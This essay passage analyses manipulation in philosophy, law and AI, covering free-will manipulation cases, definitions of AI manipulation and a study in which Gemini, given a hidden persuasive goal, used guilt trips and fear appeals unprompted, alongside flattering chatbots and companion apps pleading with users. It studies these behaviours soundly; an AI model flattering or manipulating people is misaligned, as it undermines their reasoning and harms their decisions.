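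Philosophers disagree in much the same way. Klenk argues that if manipulation were just one of these things, such as deception, a large share of people would be wrong about what it is. He finds this hard to believe, because evolution has made humans reasonably good at noticing when someone is cheating them. He suggests that if people's answers all track injustice, we no longer have to assume that so many of them are wrong.

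The experiment gives this suggestion little support. Participants couldn't choose injustice because it wasn't among the options. If Klenk is right about manipulation, participants who took deception or harm to be its underlying condition were mistaken too, unless we reinterpret what they meant. A philosopher who favours a different definition could reinterpret their answers just as freely. We also shouldn't expect people who recognize manipulation to know what it consists in, since villagers can agree which mushrooms are poisonous without agreeing why.

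Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster of features would also explain the results, because different people would be picking out different features. Klenk rejects this kind of explanation partly because a single condition is simpler. But his own condition includes the phrase "in the relevant sense", and it would no longer be simple once that phrase was spelled out.

### Chuck and Sally

The second debate is about free will. Wholesale reprogramming is a good test of whether an agent behind the influence makes a difference to the victim, because we can keep the change in her mind fixed and vary only its source. It is still a poor test of whether manipulation requires standing.

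Incompatibilists use such cases in the manipulation argument, which De Marco and Cyr set out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Its first premise is that the victim of a certain kind of manipulation isn't responsible for what she then does. Its second is that she doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. It follows that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

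Alfred Mele describes a well-known pair of cases. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it, so he freely set out to get rid of the reservations and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. When she thinks it over, she finds that the desire fits the values she now has, and she kills him that afternoon.

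Many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't, although the two have similar values and deliberate equally well when they kill. Harry Frankfurt disagreed, because he held that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on where her motives came from. John Martin Fischer suggests that the intuition about Sally is really about her autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require.

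Philosophers who accept the intuition have to say what excuses Sally, and the obvious candidate is that other people did this to her. We can test this with a case that involves no such people. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, but an electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night and changes her in much the same way. She too wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Derk Pereboom proposed a version in which a machine that formed by chance, with no designer, causes the change. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, the psychologists' intentions don't seem to be what excuses Sally.

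### Another's will or one's own capacities

Manipulator-focused views hold that being subject to another agent's will reduces a person's freedom or responsibility. Gideon Yaffe compares a prisoner whom someone raises in a dark room to make him docile with a person who grows up in the same conditions through misfortune. The captor would intervene if the prisoner began to rebel, whereas nothing would correct the other person, so more possible lives remain open to him. Robyn Repko Waller proposes a simpler condition, that people deserve less blame for an action if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. Marcela Herdova says the victim is the manipulator's tool.

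On bypassing views, Sally is excused because the new values bypassed her capacity to assess values and decide whether to keep them. Chuck used that capacity to become what he is, whereas Sally never had the chance to use hers. The storm bypassed Natalie's capacity in the same way, so on these views she is excused too.

Another of Mele's cases favours the manipulator-focused side. A goddess, Diana, creates a human embryo, knowing that in 30 years the resulting man, Ernie, will perform an action she wants. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that nobody planned his life. Many people find Ernie less responsible than Bernie. Manipulator-focused views can explain why, but bypassing views can't, because Diana acted before Ernie had any capacities to bypass.

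De Marco and Cyr raise several new problems for manipulator-focused views in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024). Suppose the psychologists were after a woman called Hallie but had the wrong address and operated on Sally. Sally kills George as before, although nobody intended her to do anything. Or suppose that, after killing George, she also kills a neighbour who saw her with the body, which the psychologists neither planned nor foresaw. If Sally wasn't responsible in the original story, she hardly seems responsible in these versions.

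| What changes the person | Do manipulator-focused views excuse the person, at least partly? | Do bypassing views? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists who want Sally to kill George | Yes | Yes |
| A storm over Natalie's house | No | Yes |
| A goddess who designs Ernie before his birth | Yes | No |
| Psychologists who operate on Sally by mistake | Mostly not | Yes |

One version of the view holds the victim responsible to the extent that her action differs from what the manipulator intended. This doesn't help much, because the psychologists might have wanted to produce someone who bakes pies for her neighbours and made a killer by mistake. Other versions make the manipulator's continuing control essential, but Sally would seem no more responsible if the psychologists died as soon as they finished operating. Views that emphasize reliable control have trouble with a beginner who gets the operation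 right once by luck, then kills most of his later patients and leaves one survivor obsessed with petting penguins.

Whether the agent actually intervenes also matters. In a famous kind of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and will make him choose a certain way if he isn't going to do so anyway. The man makes that choice on his own, and he seems fully responsible, although the neuroscientist has left him no alternative. Waller's condition gives the right answer here because the neuroscientist never intervenes. But it also implies that a man who eats a chocolate bar because his friend suggested it deserves slightly less blame for breaking his diet.

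De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has some counterintuitive results, and they don't conclude that the manipulator-focused approach is bound to fail. Ernie's case also remains a problem for the other side. Still, the pattern across their cases is hard to dismiss. They change the manipulator's luck, plans or intended target while leaving what happened to Sally almost the same, and the intuition that she isn't responsible barely changes.

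### What machines show

In *Manipulation and Machine Induction*, Xiaofei Liu (2022) defends what he calls the another-agent reply, the view that a controlling agent is what undermines the victim's responsibility. He argues that machines like Pereboom's don't seriously challenge this view. He thinks machine cases actually support it, because those who accept Sally's excuse but give a controlling agent no role in explaining it face a dilemma.

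Views that don't require a controlling agent certainly face some difficulty, because blind events shape everyone's character and most of them don't excuse anybody. Bypassing theorists can reply that the storm replaced most of Natalie's values overnight, whereas people usually have time to examine the changes in themselves. But some new parents and religious converts report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we don't normally excuse what they do afterwards. Appealing to another agent gives a neater boundary, since nobody designed these people's new values.

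De Marco thinks machine cases count against the other side. He and Cyr imagine that Mac is driving with a device that can rewrite a person's values by radio. When his truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the beam happens to hit Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. Later that day she kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac was on his way to use the device on someone else. In the other, he was on his way to use it on Claudia, so when he learns from his phone what has happened, he sits back and waits.

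The accident is the same in both versions, and De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses Claudia in one will excuse her in the other. However, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that victims lose responsibility when the manipulator's decision is the main causal source of their action. Their view may excuse Claudia only when Mac was targeting her, because only then would he have changed her even without the bump in the road. It seems absurd that her responsibility would depend on where he was driving.

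This is a serious problem for that version of the manipulator-focused view, but it is weaker evidence that agents don't matter at all. Mac programmed the device to turn someone into a killer, so a defender of the another-agent reply could say that Claudia is the victim of his will in both versions. Only the cases of Natalie's storm and Pereboom's machine exclude agents altogether, and proponents of manipulator-focused views are often willing to hold Natalie responsible.

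### From brain surgery to everyday influence

These verdicts concern responsibility, and most of them don't apply to ordinary manipulation, which leaves people in charge of what they do. Iago's scheme may reduce Othello's blame for killing Desdemona, but it doesn't remove all of it, whereas the operation seems to remove all of Sally's.

Another of Mele's examples lies between the two. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. He already feels a few resistible urges a day and occasionally gives in. A manipulator then uses subliminal messages to produce about one more urge a day. Carl yields to these extra urges about 5% of the time, so he eats roughly nine extra snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating them depends on whether the urges arose in the normal way. This seems right, but the manipulator has surely manipulated Carl.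 So the source of an influence could affect whether it was manipulation even if it doesn't affect the target's responsibility.

Natalie's case supports the same conclusion. One can believe that the storm excuses her as fully as the psychologists excuse Sally and still find it strange to say that the storm manipulated her. Her situation is like Othello's after the nightmare. The two cases do suggest that a person's judgement can be damaged just as badly without an agent, which matters for questions about consent and protection.

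The wrong-address case carries over better. Suppose a swindler writes a begging letter in the name of a long-lost cousin, and the postman delivers it to the house next door. The woman who lives there has a lost cousin of her own, and she sends money. The swindler doesn't know she exists and so had no intentions towards her, but she can still reasonably say that the letter manipulated her. So even if manipulation requires an intention, the intention need not be directed at the person manipulated. The explanatory condition gives the same result, because the swindler chose the letter's wording to get past people's judgement.

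Yaffe's point about correction gives targets a practical reason to care about what is influencing them. Suppose a walker comes to a signpost that wrongly points towards a quarry, and each such sign has a 1 in 2 chance of fooling her. If the wind turned the sign, she has a 50% chance of going astray. If a robber turned it and will turn another each time she ignores one, up to two more, the chance rises to 87.5%. But the source doesn't need a mind for this to matter. Yaffe discusses a robotic tutor that keeps a pupil on course without having any intentions, and a mechanism that kept turning the signs until the walker reached the quarry would be just as dangerous as the robber.

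Agents can also matter to the target for a reason that has little to do with freedom or danger. Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016) cites *The Truman Show*, in which Truman is appalled to discover that he has been living out someone else's plan. Part of what appals him must be that his wife and best friend were actors. A man who had led much the same life by chance, with a wife and a friend who meant what they said, would have nothing like this to discover. Likewise, if the woman who gave up her evening learns that a friend only pretended to be disappointed, she may start to doubt the friend's earlier kindnesses. If the request came from a program, she has lost only the evening, unless she thought of the program as a friend.

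## Which machines and designs manipulate, and who answers for it?

A swindler who has a language model write a thousand begging letters is manipulating people, and the model is his tool. This description fits less well when an algorithm selects cliffhangers because they keep people watching, and nobody at the company knows it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly distinguishes generative AI that people use to manipulate from generative AI that may itself be manipulative. Accounts based on a manipulator's intentions apply easily to the swindler, but for the algorithm they leave only the question of whether its designers or deployers wanted to manipulate anyone.

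The same machine can be a tool in one respect and not in another. A company uses its feed as a tool to hold people's attention. But if the feed has a trick the company doesn't know about, the company isn't using that trick, even if it profits from it. Similarly, a thief's accomplice may be following orders when he distracts a jeweller and acting on his own when he also talks her out of her ring. So it is more useful to ask whether somebody is using a particular feature to manipulate people than whether somebody is using the whole machine to do so.

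### Five artefacts

The accounts of manipulation give different answers about machines and designs, and the answers depend on details, so suppose the following.

A feed picks whichever clip has the highest predicted watch time, and the clips' cliffhangers keep a viewer up two hours longer than she would choose. A chatbot that its company trained on users' ratings praises a weak business plan, and the user quits her job. An airline pre-ticks the travel insurance box because this sells more insurance. A slot machine's maker programs it to stop one symbol short of the jackpot more often than it would by chance, because players who nearly win keep playing.

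The underpasses Langdon Winner described, on the roads to Jones Beach near New York, were too low for buses. Winner says the planner Robert Moses had them built that way to keep out poor and Black people, who mostly travelled by bus.

| | Watch-time feed | Flattering chatbot | Pre-ticked box | Slot machine | Low underpasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron's mental element | Disputed | Disputed | Met by the airline | Met by the maker | Disputed |
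| Barnhill's definition | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Explanatory condition | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Indifference account | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Klenk's injustice account | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Attribution condition | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Disputed | Not met |

Baron's mental element, the explanatory condition and the attribution condition are only supposed to be necessary for manipulation, so "met" means the condition doesn't rule out the case. The other three rows are definitions, so "yes" means people are being manipulated by that definition.

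To apply Baron's condition, an investigator has to find out what people had in mind. The airline and the maker of the slot machine each chose a feature to get customers to spend, and took little care over whether the customers had reason to. The feed's owner wants people to watch, but whether it took too little care depends on what it knew, or should have known, about the tricks that training for watch time tends to produce. The chatbot raises the same question and a further one, because some people would say that the chatbot itself has aims. On the stronger version of the agency condition, it would also have to owe its users some concern. The dispute over the underpasses is about history. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that those parkways were closed to buses anyway, in which case the height of the bridges is poor evidence of what Moses intended.

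Applying Barnhill's definition requires knowing what the people influenced came to believe, want or feel, and whether this fell short of an ideal. The viewer's craving for the next clip, the user's faith in her plan and the gambler's sense that a win is close all seem to fall short. The box may meet the definition for only some passengers, because those who take the tick for a recommendation acquire a false belief, while those who never notice it may acquire no belief, desire or emotion. The underpasses fall outside the definition because a woman whose bus can't reach the beach may see her situation accurately.

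Whether a feature meets the explanatory condition depends on its history. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible histories for chatbots. If people gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them, training made flattery more frequent because it worked on people. But a model can also pick up flattery by imitating text from the internet, in which case it flatters because that text contained a lot of flattery. One could reply that people flatter one another in writing partly because flattery works, so this history also leads back to its effect. The condition doesn't specify how far back an explanation may go. The underpasses meet the condition only if Winner is right about Moses. Even then, they fail the other requirement that Pepp and colleagues impose, because they keep people away by stopping buses rather than by getting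 past anyone's judgement.

To apply the indifference account, one has to know what a feature is for and whether the means were chosen because they show people their reasons. The feed, the box and the slot machine are easy cases. The chatbot is disputed because its praise is there to earn ratings even when the plan it praises is excellent. The useful clip about boiler repair raises the same problem. If Moses wanted the underpasses to keep people away, they count as manipulative on this account, but so does every locked gate, unless "influence" excludes physical barriers.

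Klenk's injustice account depends on people's rights, which can't be discovered by inspecting the machine. European Union law entitles consumers to a refund when a trader obtains an extra payment through a pre-ticked box. If legal rights are what count, the airline's box manipulates a passenger in Lisbon but not one in a country without such a rule. If Klenk means moral rights, he has to say whether people have a moral right to a box that starts unticked. A right not to be told false things would cover the chatbot's user, provided somebody owes it to her. It is less clear that anyone has a right to a feed that doesn't keep her from going to bed. The gambler partly resembles Wildman's chess player, who falls for a feint within the rules, but chess players expect feints, and gamblers may not know that somebody arranged the near misses. Klenk himself accepts the underpasses as a case of manipulation.

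Whether an artefact meets the attribution condition depends on how people see it. A chatbot's user may know that it has no mind and still warm to its praise as she would to a friend's, so whether the chatbot meets the condition depends on whether a social response is enough. Some gamblers plead with a machine or feel that it owes them a win, but near misses probably work on players who do neither.

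The accounts of manipulation disagree about every artefact, and under all but one of them, whether the chatbot manipulates is disputed. Complete records of the chatbot's training might settle whether it meets the explanatory condition, but not what its makers should have foreseen or what anybody owes its users.

### Definitions written for AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems need a definition of manipulation they can apply without first deciding whether a system has a mind. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed an early one in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person's response to it benefits the system and the communication works by bypassing the person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

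Benefit takes the place of intention here, and means a better score on whatever the system's training rewards, such as users' ratings. If a chatbot flatters a user and she rates it highly as a result, it has benefited. If it gives her the wrong date for Easter and gains nothing, it has only made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues borrowed this approach from biologists who study animal signals. They also cite Baron, but this support is limited because Baron does require an intent to get somebody to do something.

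They admit that the definition is broad. It covers a story that plays on the reader's emotions, a joke that works by briefly causing a false belief, and frightening pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. They accepted this because they wanted to know about all such behaviour, including the harmless kind. The definition is also too narrow in one respect. A model that has only learned to predict text may produce guilt trips because novels contain them, even though its training score doesn't depend on how any reader responds. Carroll and colleagues make this point when they argue that we have to look at the training data as well as the objective.

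Their own 2023 paper discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't propose a definition. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and check whether any path leads from the system's output, through a change in the person, to the reward.

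Suppose a feed earns a point for every minute somebody watches. One clip would hold a viewer for 15 minutes and leave her content, and she wouldn't come back that month. Another would hold her for only 10 minutes but leave her restless, so she would come back for another 30 during the month. If training counts only the minutes spent on the next clip, the first clip scores higher, by 15 points to 10. If training counts the whole month, the second scores higher, by 40 to 15, which creates an incentive to make her restless.

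A system may have an incentive and never act on it, for example because it had too little training. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they ascribe to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. They argue that a definition without intent would be too broad, because a system that tries things at random might do something covert, harmful and rewarding by accident. But researchers don't agree on how to detect intent in a machine, so a definition that includes it is hard to use.

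They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This division omits nagging, which is neither persuasion nor coercion. Harm is hard to measure because one has to compare the person with how she would have been without the system, and it is unclear whether that means a feed in random order, a competitor's feed or no feed.

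Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) avoids most of these questions by looking only at how the influence affects a person's choice. It defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the publicly available information that bears on the choice and enough time to think it over. The definition doesn't assume that she reasons well. It is meant to let researchers put real people in roughly these conditions and observe the result, without deciding for them what is rational or good.

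The woman with the business plan resigns from a job she would have kept without the chatbot. Suppose that after two weeks with market data and the accounts of similar firms, she would regard resigning as the worse choice for someone in her position. Then the chatbot's praise was manipulative, provided that it tends to have this effect, regardless of how the praise came about or what anyone intended.

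Tarsney leaves mental states out of his definition because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous either way. Even a definition that requires only that a system behave as if it were pursuing an incentive seems too demanding to him, because the system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of aims and still push people steadily in one direction.

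Tarsney's definition counts some innocent mistakes as manipulation. If a chatbot misreads a timetable and gives its user the wrong time, so that she misses the last train, its statement has led her away from the choice she would have endorsed, but it would be odd to say that the chatbot manipulated her. The definition also excludes manipulation for a good end. A chatbot might make a smoker feel so guilty about his children that he gives up cigarettes, as he would have wished to do on reflection. Renzo would probably call this manipulation.

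Tarsney is proposing a standard for AI systems that is deliberately stricter than the one people apply to each other, partly because a system can produce misleading messages in enormous numbers. These objections therefore matter less than they would if he were describing what people ordinarily mean. Such a standard may well cover mistakes about trains. The smoker case is a more serious problem, since many people would want to know that a chatbot had set out to make them feel guilty, whatever the result.

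### Guilt trips and their results

Whether manipulative methods work is partly an empirical question. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examined it by measuring a model's methods and its results separately. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

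Participants rated their opinion on something, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. Some then talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers always gave the model the hidden goal of moving people towards one side. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they prescribed no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

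Another language model then checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

The next table gives the odds that people who began on the opposite side changed sides, relative to the odds for those who read the cards. A value of 1 means the conversation did no better than the cards, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

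| | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Investment | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Health supplements | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |

In the investment experiments, for example, 35% of the card readers changed sides, compared with 62% of those who talked to the model given only a goal and 65% of those who talked to the model told to use manipulative tactics. On public policy, the second model used the tactics more than three times as often as the first but didn't change significantly more minds. The instructions did affect opinions about supplements, but how often the model used the tactics there is unknown, because the researchers checked their automatic judge's accuracy only on policy conversations.

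People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set that the researchers had chosen to be hard.

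The results don't measure how many people the model manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people convinced by good arguments. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in ways unrelated to manipulation, such as letting people ask about what they don't understand. But the study counts against judging a system by its methods alone or its results alone. A guilt trip that moves nobody is harmless by Tarsney's standard, but Akbulut and colleagues consider it wrong in itself because it is an attempt to get around a person's reasoning.

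The researchers define manipulation as deliberately bypassing people's capacity to reason, but their judge looked only at the model's words, which can't show whether anything was deliberate. The 8.8% is interesting because the researchers wanted to change people's minds and had forbidden deception, so they didn't ask for the guilt trips and scare stories that turned up anyway.

The researchers also generated conversations in which a second language model played the participant. The tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the instructions asked for them, 22.3% when the model had only the persuasive goal, and 1.9% when its task was just to help the participant decide. Rates with real people might be quite different, but the comparison suggests that giving a model a persuasive goal greatly increases manipulation that nobody asked for. Anyone who gives a model such a goal therefore now has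 some reason to expect manipulation, even without asking for it.

### "The objective, or the effect"

The first prohibition in the European Union's AI Act deals with intention. Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. As in the 2023 draft, this must also cause significant harm or be likely to cause it.

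Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) likewise treat intention as unnecessary. The recital does make some allowance for companies when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee. It also avoids the narrowest form of the covert view, because the ban covers people who are aware of a subliminal technique but can't resist it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

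The word "purposefully", already in the draft Act, is awkward because a feed may have learned a trick that nobody wanted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while legislators were still negotiating the text, proposed defining deception as an intentional act by the AI system. This would attribute the purpose to the machine, and a company could defend itself by arguing that its machine has no intentions. Klenk's idea of function suggests a better reading, in which a technique is purposeful if it is there to influence people, whether a designer chose it or an algorithm kept it because it worked. The text permits this reading but doesn't clearly require it.

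The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, states on its page *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, that authorities must assess each case individually, and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Many manipulative systems will fall outside the ban because the harm they do isn't significant. A viewer who loses two hours' sleep once probably has no case, but might if it happened every night for a year. Experiments can't easily settle which harms are significant because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. The slot machine, the box and the underpasses are presumably outside the Act altogether, because they need not involve AI.

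Other laws treat intention differently. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, whereas the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis on American laws against deceptive trading, most of which don't require intent. Courts still treat intent as important evidence, but nobody knows what evidence of intent would look like for an algorithm.

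### Influence that nobody intended

A feed can't owe its viewers anything, so if they are wronged, someone else must have wronged them, most obviously the people who design the feed or those who put it to use. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even as those systems become less predictable. The usual objection is that people can't fairly be held responsible for something they neither intended nor could have foreseen. Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer whose algorithm ends up recommending videos that urge insurrection, though the engineer wanted only to show people things that interested them.

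This objection weakens once the company learns what the algorithm is doing, because people can become responsible for an influence by keeping it, even if nobody intended it at the start. Suppose the algorithm settles on the videos in January, viewers start to complain in March, and the company investigates, understands what is happening and leaves the system running until June because revenue is up. In January the engineer may have been blameless, or at most careless in not testing for such effects. From March on, the company fits Baron's description fairly well, since it intends people to watch and takes too little care over how it gets them to.

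Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as evidence accumulates. After the study of companion apps, a company can hardly claim surprise that its chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye. The wellbeing app in that study produced no such pleas, which suggests companies can avoid them.

Sometimes the responsibility is divided. Suppose a charity rents a language model from a developer and tells it to raise as much money as possible, and the model makes elderly donors feel guilty. The developer supplied a model that tends to do this when given a persuasive goal, and the charity gave it that goal and didn't read the conversations. Neither wanted the guilt trips, but each could have prevented them. A donor who gave more than she could afford has a complaint against both, just as a driver might have a complaint against both the manufacturer and the garage if a badly designed brake and careless servicing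 together caused an accident. Her complaint is about what they failed to do, so she doesn't have to show that either meant to manipulate her.

Holding companies responsible in this way may treat them as manipulators when they have only been negligent. That is a fair objection when blame or punishment is at issue, because an executive who orders a team to exploit lonely people has done something worse than one who never asked how the chatbot kept its users. But the law could put the two cases in separate categories, as it does with direct and indirect discrimination.

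The underpasses show that someone other than the creator of an influence can answer for it. Moses died in 1981. Whatever he intended, the authority in charge of the roads can decide whether people without cars have another way to reach the beach, and those people can complain to the authority if it does nothing.

### Manipulation or only harm

In some cases nobody is answerable for the harm. The frightening version of the chain letter came from a copying error, and each person who passed it on was frightened too. If none of them did anything they should have known was wrong, then nobody wronged the readers. The readers were still harmed, as people are when a storm damages their house, but it seems misleading to call this a wrong when there is no wrongdoer.

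The letter may still manipulate people, even harmfully, without anyone having wronged them. Klenk's injustice account rules this out, because it holds that without an injustice there is no manipulated behaviour. But as Cohen argues, manipulation can be innocent even when an agent is behind it. A friend may, for example, harmlessly manipulate someone into cheering up. So the absence of a wrong can't by itself show that there was no manipulation.

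One practical reason to distinguish between calling the letter's effect manipulation and calling it simply harm is that the two need different remedies. If a misprint in a timetable makes people miss their train, correcting the misprint solves the problem. But if a company removes the clip whose cliffhangers keep viewers up at night, a feed that maximises watch time will replace it with the next most gripping clip. To stop this, the company has to change what the feed selects for. Calling the feed's influence manipulation, and not just harm, gives the company a reason to look for the process that keeps producing it.

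This reason supports the explanatory condition better than it supports Tarsney's definition, which treats the misprint and the cliffhanger alike. People who reserve the word "manipulation" for agents can still recommend the same remedy.
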